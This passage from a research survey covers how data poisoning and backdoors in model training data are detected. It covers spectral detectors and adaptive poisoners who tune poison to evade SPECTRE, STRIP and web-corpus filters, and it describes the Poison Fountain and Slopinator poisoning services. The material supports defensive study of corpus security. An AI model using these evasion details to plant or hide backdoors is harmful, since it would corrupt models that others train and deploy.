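Suppose the log probabilities of four tokens are −3, −3, −3 and −3 in one text and −1, −1, −1 and −9 in another. Both average −3, so both texts have a perplexity of about 20, but the variance is 0 in the first and 12 in the second. A person who puts one surprising word in a plain sentence produces something like the second pattern.

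*Detecting Subtle Differences between Human and Model Languages* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the sequence of values as a signal. It rescales the signal so that every text has the same average and variance, then applies a Fourier transform, which measures the signal's strength at each frequency. In most of the paper's data, machine-written texts had stronger signals than human-written ones at the lowest frequencies.

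The researchers tested this on nine sets of 150 pairs, each with one human-written and one machine-written text that began the same way. A classifier that judged each text alone was right 58% to 83% of the time. A simpler rule that picked the human text out of each pair was right 61% to 95% of the time, and beat Fast-DetectGPT, a leading detector, on two of the nine sets. The pairwise figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the frequency range that worked best on each set. The rule is also of little use to a corpus builder, who doesn't have a matching human-written text for every web page.

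Part of the signal comes simply from how GPT-4 opens its answers. In one set of medical questions, 88 of GPT-4's 150 answers began with "Yes" or "No", and none of the human answers did. When Xu and colleagues deleted those words, GPT-4's spectrum moved closer to the human one. A detector that relies on habits like this may stop working on the next model if its habits differ.

*SpecDetect* (2025) starts from the idea that human writing has larger swings in token probability. As Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, explain, the method measures the total energy of the signal over all frequencies. By a standard result called Parseval's identity, a text of *N* tokens satisfies

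average spectral energy = *N* × variance of the log probabilities

For texts of equal length, this score is therefore just the variance, which a defender could calculate without a Fourier transform. Xu's team removes the variance by rescaling, so the two methods rely on different properties of the text.

Luo and colleagues tested the energy score on news, stories and explanatory answers. It was weak on 30-word passages and improved as length increased to 150 words. It was also less accurate when the model's word choices were more random. At the most random settings, machine-written text could vary more than human text, reversing the difference the test relies on. *WaveDetect* (2026) replaces the Fourier transform with wavelets, which also record where in the text each change occurs, and trains a neural network to recognise the patterns.

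Xu's and Luo's teams did not test their methods on tarpit pages or a pretraining corpus, and the energy score might well misclassify tarpit pages. The nonsense from Nepenthes often contains words that a language model finds very unlikely, and large swings in likelihood count as a sign of human writing. The score would be more likely to flag the fluent articles in Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which are supposed to be accurate.

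## Poisoners who know the detector

In most of the spectral experiments, the attacker did not try to evade the test. A real attacker can read the research, run published filters and revise the poison until it passes. An attacker who uses knowledge of the detector to design the poison is an *adaptive poisoner*. Their success depends on what they know about the defence and how much of the data they control.

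### What the attacker knows and controls

FineWeb's rules are public, so anyone can check whether a page would pass them before putting it online. They can try as many versions as they like without anyone noticing. A company's private filters are much harder to study, because an attacker would have to publish some pages, wait for a new model and guess from its behaviour which pages had got through.

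An attacker also can't easily check in advance whether the poison will pass a spectral test, because the test depends on a model that the defender hasn't trained yet. The attacker can train a similar model on similar data and hope that the poison behaves the same way in both. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* assumes that the attacker has the training data and knows the network's design and the training algorithm, but the defender still trains the model.

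Attackers who train the model themselves can do much more. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how they can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. This is a danger for anyone who gets a model from an untrustworthy supplier. The method doesn't apply to people who poison web pages, because they influence the data but not the training.

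Many poisoners don't control a whole document. Graf and colleagues found that someone who posts a comment can barely change how the filters score the page around it. This limit doesn't apply to the operator of a poisoning service, who writes the entire document.

### Poison without a visible trigger

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, designed poisoned images to get past a human reviewer. Every poisoned image has the correct label, and none shows the trigger. The attacker needs a copy of the pretrained model that the victim will fine-tune.

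The researchers chose ten random pairs of labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each pair, they fine-tuned a model to tell the two labels apart, using 800 clean images per label and 100 poisoned images under the target label. On average, the models classified 98.2% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 43.7% of the images that carried the trigger.

They then ran the 2018 spectral test and gave it the poisoned label, which a real defender wouldn't know. The test flagged 135 of the 900 images under that label. It found none of the 100 poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and 8 and 55 of them in the other two.

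A random choice of 135 images would have included about 15 poisoned ones each time, and the chance of including none is less than one in ten million. The poisoned images must therefore have had consistently lower scores than many clean ones. This would happen if the clean images varied most in a direction unrelated to the poison, a problem that SPECTRE later addressed.

The experiment also favoured the attacker. In the main setup, fine-tuning changed only the model's last layer, so training had little opportunity to produce the stronger response to the trigger that the spectral test depends on. In a variant of the experiment, training three layers instead of one weakened the attack, raising accuracy on images with the trigger from 50.4% to 64.6%. A language model pretrained from scratch has no fixed layers for an attacker to study in advance.

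### Four detectors with the same weakness

Qi and colleagues had the victim train a new model from scratch, which makes the attacker's task harder. They tested the 2018 spectral test, activation clustering, SPECTRE and SCAn, another method that looks for two groups of representations under one label. All four rely on latent separability, meaning that the model represents poisoned and clean examples differently enough to tell them apart. They designed two kinds of poison whose representations stayed mixed with the clean ones, one using a faint pattern blended into the picture and the other using small patches.

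Each attack mislabelled 150 CIFAR-10 images, about 0.3% of the training set. Without a defence, the blended trigger worked 76.5% of the time and the patches 97.5%. The table gives averages over three runs, and each pair of figures lists the blended attack first. The second column shows the range over six ordinary attacks.

| Detector | Ordinary poison found | Adaptive poison found | Clean images lost | Adaptive backdoor success after cleaning |
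|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 spectral test | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3%, 10.0% | 4.5%, 4.5% | 62.0%, 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 76.0%, 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0%, 0% | 1.2%, 0% | 78.2%, 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9%, 0% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 69.0%, 94.8% |

SPECTRE gives the clearest comparison because it found nearly all the ordinary poison. Activation clustering and SCAn each missed at least one ordinary attack completely, so the disguise explains less of their zero scores. When results depended on whether training used shifted and mirrored copies of the images, the researchers reported whichever result was better for the defender.

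Tests on other data and networks gave less uniform results. On traffic signs, the 2018 test found 43.0% of the blended poison and 74.4% of the patches, but it also discarded 17.9% and 25.4% of the clean images. SPECTRE found none of the poison there, but it also missed three of the four ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a different network, VGG-16, the 2018 test found more than half of both kinds of poison, while SPECTRE again found none. With a third network, MobileNet-V2, the 2018 test found less than 4%. An attacker who doesn't know which network the defender will use can't be sure of evading the 2018 test.

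The poison also left some trace, which the four detectors missed. Knowing which images were poisoned, Qi and colleagues could still find a boundary that partly separated those images from the clean ones. A better detector might find the trace without that knowledge, but Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could remove it entirely.

### Does poison have to stand out?

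Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, had found a similar weakness in five simpler outlier tests, including tests for examples that lie far from the average of their label or far from their nearest neighbours. Attacks from earlier papers, which ignored such defences, all failed, but attacks designed to evade them succeeded. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

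Outlier tests work well against independent mistakes, because each mistake is unusual in its own way. But an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples so that they are close to each other, and a test that flags examples without close neighbours will miss them. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes the same criticism of the spectral test and activation clustering, which also rely on poison lying far from clean data.

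The error rates don't carry over to web text. Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows all the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They attacked simple two-label classifiers and tried to make them less accurate overall, without a trigger. In a corpus of 155 million documents, 3% poison would be more than 4.6 million documents. The poison also only had to pass automatic tests, so a person reading it might have noticed something odd. The point about coordination doesn't depend on these conditions.

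Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a more general argument in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify other images as cats when they added a hat. An attacker may not even need to change the training data, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". Other researchers found that antlers have a similar effect with "deer" on CIFAR-10.

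A trigger is a pattern that predicts a label, and so are antlers. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a good formal description of what natural images look like, so nothing in the data marks one pattern as malicious and the other as innocent. They conclude that every detector has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Each assumption has a corresponding way to fail:

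| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups | The poison stays mixed with clean examples |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help a model with clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Every feature the model needs is too common for an attacker to imitate | The model needs rare features too |

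Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples rather than a proof. Their argument is consistent with a detector working very well as long as the detector's assumption holds.

### When no single document is wrong

The argument probably applies even more strongly to web text, because language models learn many legitimate triggers. A licence notice at the top of a file predicts source code, and a particular heading on a bilingual website may always come before a passage in German. The language-switching trigger that Souly and colleagues planted would give a model much the same kind of pattern to learn.

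Some poison consists of documents that are individually harmless. The passages by Graf and colleagues express a preference for Citroen over Renault that many drivers sincerely hold, and each German answer in *Homeopathic Learning* can be correct. The problem in both cases is the pattern across many documents. A filter that judges one document at a time would miss this pattern even if it judged each one correctly.

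Even a defender who counts repeated claims across websites would still need an assumption about how honest opinions spread.

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument applies to a defender who has only the training data. A defender with other information can do better. For example, they can check a programming library's official documentation to see whether a function exists, even when the faulty code looks normal. They can also use a list of known traps without any theory about how poison differs from clean text.

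### Can training make filtering unnecessary?

Instead of searching for poison, a defender might use a training method that isn't affected by it. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, compared the two approaches for classifiers with two labels. Their framework makes several assumptions:

- a perfect classifier exists among those the training method can choose from;
- the trigger doesn't change an example's correct label;
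- the poisoned examples have the wrong label;
- the defender knows the family of possible triggers, but not which one the attacker chose.

Under these and some more technical conditions, they find that learning a classifier that resists the backdoor is nearly equivalent to finding and deleting the poisoned examples. Deleting those examples helps with learning because the defender can then train on clean data. The reverse is also plausible, because a classifier that resists the backdoor gives the correct label even when the trigger is present. The defender can run it on the training set and delete each example whose recorded label differs from its prediction.

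*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates this result and adds that the two problems are also computationally equivalent if there is an efficient way to train against the whole family of triggers.

Web text meets hardly any of these conditions. An unfinished sentence usually has many acceptable next words, so there is no perfect classifier. Nobody can list every phrase that might be a trigger. The framework doesn't cover correctly labeled poison, like that of Saha and colleagues, even for images. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that someone training a language model has to filter the data, or that filtering would be enough.

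Another of Manoj and Blum's results seems more relevant. They define *memorization capacity* as, roughly, how much a model can memorise about inputs that never occur in normal data while still handling normal data correctly. They prove that in some simple models with spare memorization capacity, the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs doesn't depend on the number of clean ones. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in language models four years later. The proof covers much simpler models, so it doesn't explain the later result, but it makes that result less surprising.

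In this framework, a model with no spare capacity is immune to backdoors. This is little help to someone training a large language model, which can memorise a great deal.

### Watching how a model learns

Khaddaj and colleagues also propose a detector with an assumption that an attacker can't cheaply avoid. It assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as

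*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

where *g*(*k*) measures how well a model handles an example with the feature, on average, after training on *k* other examples that have it. A working backdoor has to take the model from ignoring the trigger to obeying it within a limited number of examples, so somewhere along the way, each additional example must have a large effect. An attacker who weakens the trigger to escape detection also weakens the backdoor.

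For each of eight attacks, the researchers estimated these effects by training 100,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10, usually half of it. They then removed the 10% of images that looked most suspicious (20% in one case) and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger was between 10.7% and 75.6% before removal and between 83.1% and 85.1% afterwards, about the same as on ordinary images.

A rival method that assumes poisoned examples don't help with clean ones did slightly better in six of the eight tests, but reached only 71.3% in one. All eight tests used standard attacks, so the results don't show how either method would do against an adaptive poisoner.

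The assumption failed at first in a test with 5% poison. Each random half of the data contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, and the estimated strength of the trigger fell to almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half fixed this. But the researchers diagnosed the problem using images they knew to be poisoned, and a defender wouldn't know which images those were. The method is also impractical for large language models because it would require pretraining one 100,000 times.

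Anti-Backdoor Learning needs much less computation. It sets aside the 1% of examples with the smallest errors during training, because its developers expect these to include the poison. In tests by Qi and colleagues, none of the images it set aside contained their adaptive poison. For two ordinary attacks, 0.4% and 4.2% of the images it set aside were poisoned, compared with 0.3% for a random choice.

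Defenders can also divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each poisoned document then affects only one model, so the defender can guarantee that a small number of poisoned documents won't change the result. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so knowing about the defence is little help to an attacker. But Khaddaj and colleagues point out that the method makes the classifier much less accurate and that the guarantee covers only a very small number of poisoned examples.

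Voting looks unpromising as a defense for language models. To outvote 250 models that may each have trained on one poisoned document, a defender needs at least 251 others that agree, or 501 in total. If a corpus of 155 million documents were divided among them, each model would train on about 309,000.

### What evasion costs the attacker

The disguise that Qi and colleagues used made their attack less effective. They could strengthen the disguise in steps, and the table shows four of the ten settings for the blended attack.

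| Strength of disguise | Success without a defence | Poison that SPECTRE found | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Moderate | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| As in the main experiment | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Strongest | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

The attacker loses about 12 percentage points of success between the first row and the third but gains far more once the defender uses SPECTRE, so the disguise is clearly worthwhile for this attacker. The disguise also required altering two to three times as many images in total. It stopped working well when the number of mislabelled images reached about 1,000, so an attacker can't keep adding poison to make up for a weaker backdoor.

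Attacks that evaded one family of tests were still vulnerable to some other defenses. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model, cut the patch attack's success rate to 2.2% but left the blended attack's at 72.4%. Retraining the model with the help of trusted images cut the blended attack's success rate to 9.5% and the patch attack's to 19.5%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from about 92% to 81%. Both methods repair a model without identifying the poisoned examples, so someone building a corpus would still not know which pages to remove.

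A filter called STRIP, which checks each input to the finished model, caught 99.0% of the images with the strongest version of the patch trigger. The attacker can use a weaker version:

| Success of the trigger | Images that STRIP caught |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 99.0% |
| 86.5% | 70.0% |
| 59.7% | 35.0% |
| 25.6% | 5.3% |

If detection and success were independent, about 1% of attempts in the first row and about 39% in the third would succeed undetected. The true figures may be lower, because the images that work against the model are probably also the easiest for the filter to detect. The filter more than halves the attacker's best result.

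These results favour using several tests with different assumptions. Two tests that each miss 10% of the poison would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but an attacker who knows both will look for poison that escapes both, so the two can miss more than that. Adding tests can also increase false alarms. Two tests that each flag 0.1% of clean documents can together flag up to 0.2%.

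### New hosts, formats and generators

Avoiding crawl evidence takes less expertise than avoiding a spectral test. An attacker can move to a new domain when a list includes the old one, replace the program that generates the text, or change the page format. Zhang and colleagues found that changing just the punctuation at the end of each paragraph can determine whether a tarpit page passes FineWeb's filters.

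Poison Fountain has repeatedly done the last of these, releasing 11 new versions between February and June 2026, or roughly one every two weeks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developer announced them in the service's Reddit forum.

The developer wrote 53.6% of the forum's posts with a known author. The project may therefore depend heavily on one person.

Frequent updates don't show that the developer was responding to detectors. Zhang and colleagues report the number of versions but not what changed in each one or why. A new version could add a programming language, fix a bug or make the mistakes harder to spot.

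There is weak evidence that the code didn't need to change to pass the filters. All ten code documents that Common Crawl stored from the feed between January and June passed the StarCoder2 pipeline, which is consistent with the survival rate of the code that the researchers collected in August. But ten documents are too few to detect a moderate change in that rate.

The evidence for other kinds of adaptation is also incomplete:

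| Change | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 11 announced versions in five months | That any version was meant to evade a detector |
| Route | A tool called Slopinator packages poisoned code as repositories and uploads them to GitHub | That its repositories have entered a training set |
| Format | Researchers changed a tarpit's format and its survival rate rose or fell | That a tarpit's operator has done this to pass a filter |
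| Host | Attackers can buy expired domains cheaply | That operators of traps change domains to escape a list |

Slopinator could bring faulty code to StarCoder2, which Poison Fountain's web feed doesn't reach. It also removes the most useful crawl evidence. A builder can block a poisoning service's address but not all of GitHub, so they would have to check each account's history instead. Zhang and colleagues did not test Slopinator, because that would have meant creating accounts and uploading repositories to a public site.

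Defences that are weak separately can make an attack difficult when combined. Suppose an attacker wants 250 documents in a corpus, writes text that survives filtering as often as Poison Fountain's, and faces a limit of 100 crawled pages per host. At FineWeb's 13.0% survival rate, they need about 1,900 crawled pages and 20 hosts. At DCLM-baseline's 0.1%, they need 250,000 pages and 2,500 hosts. The stricter pipeline also discards more good text.

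The defender has one advantage over someone who poisons a crawl, because a stored page can't change. A new version of Poison Fountain affects only pages that crawlers collect after its release. If a builder keeps the original captures, they can test them years later with a detector that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the poison. Tools that artists use to protect their pictures from AI training have had a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which these protections became weaker once the people training models adapted to them or enlarged the images first.
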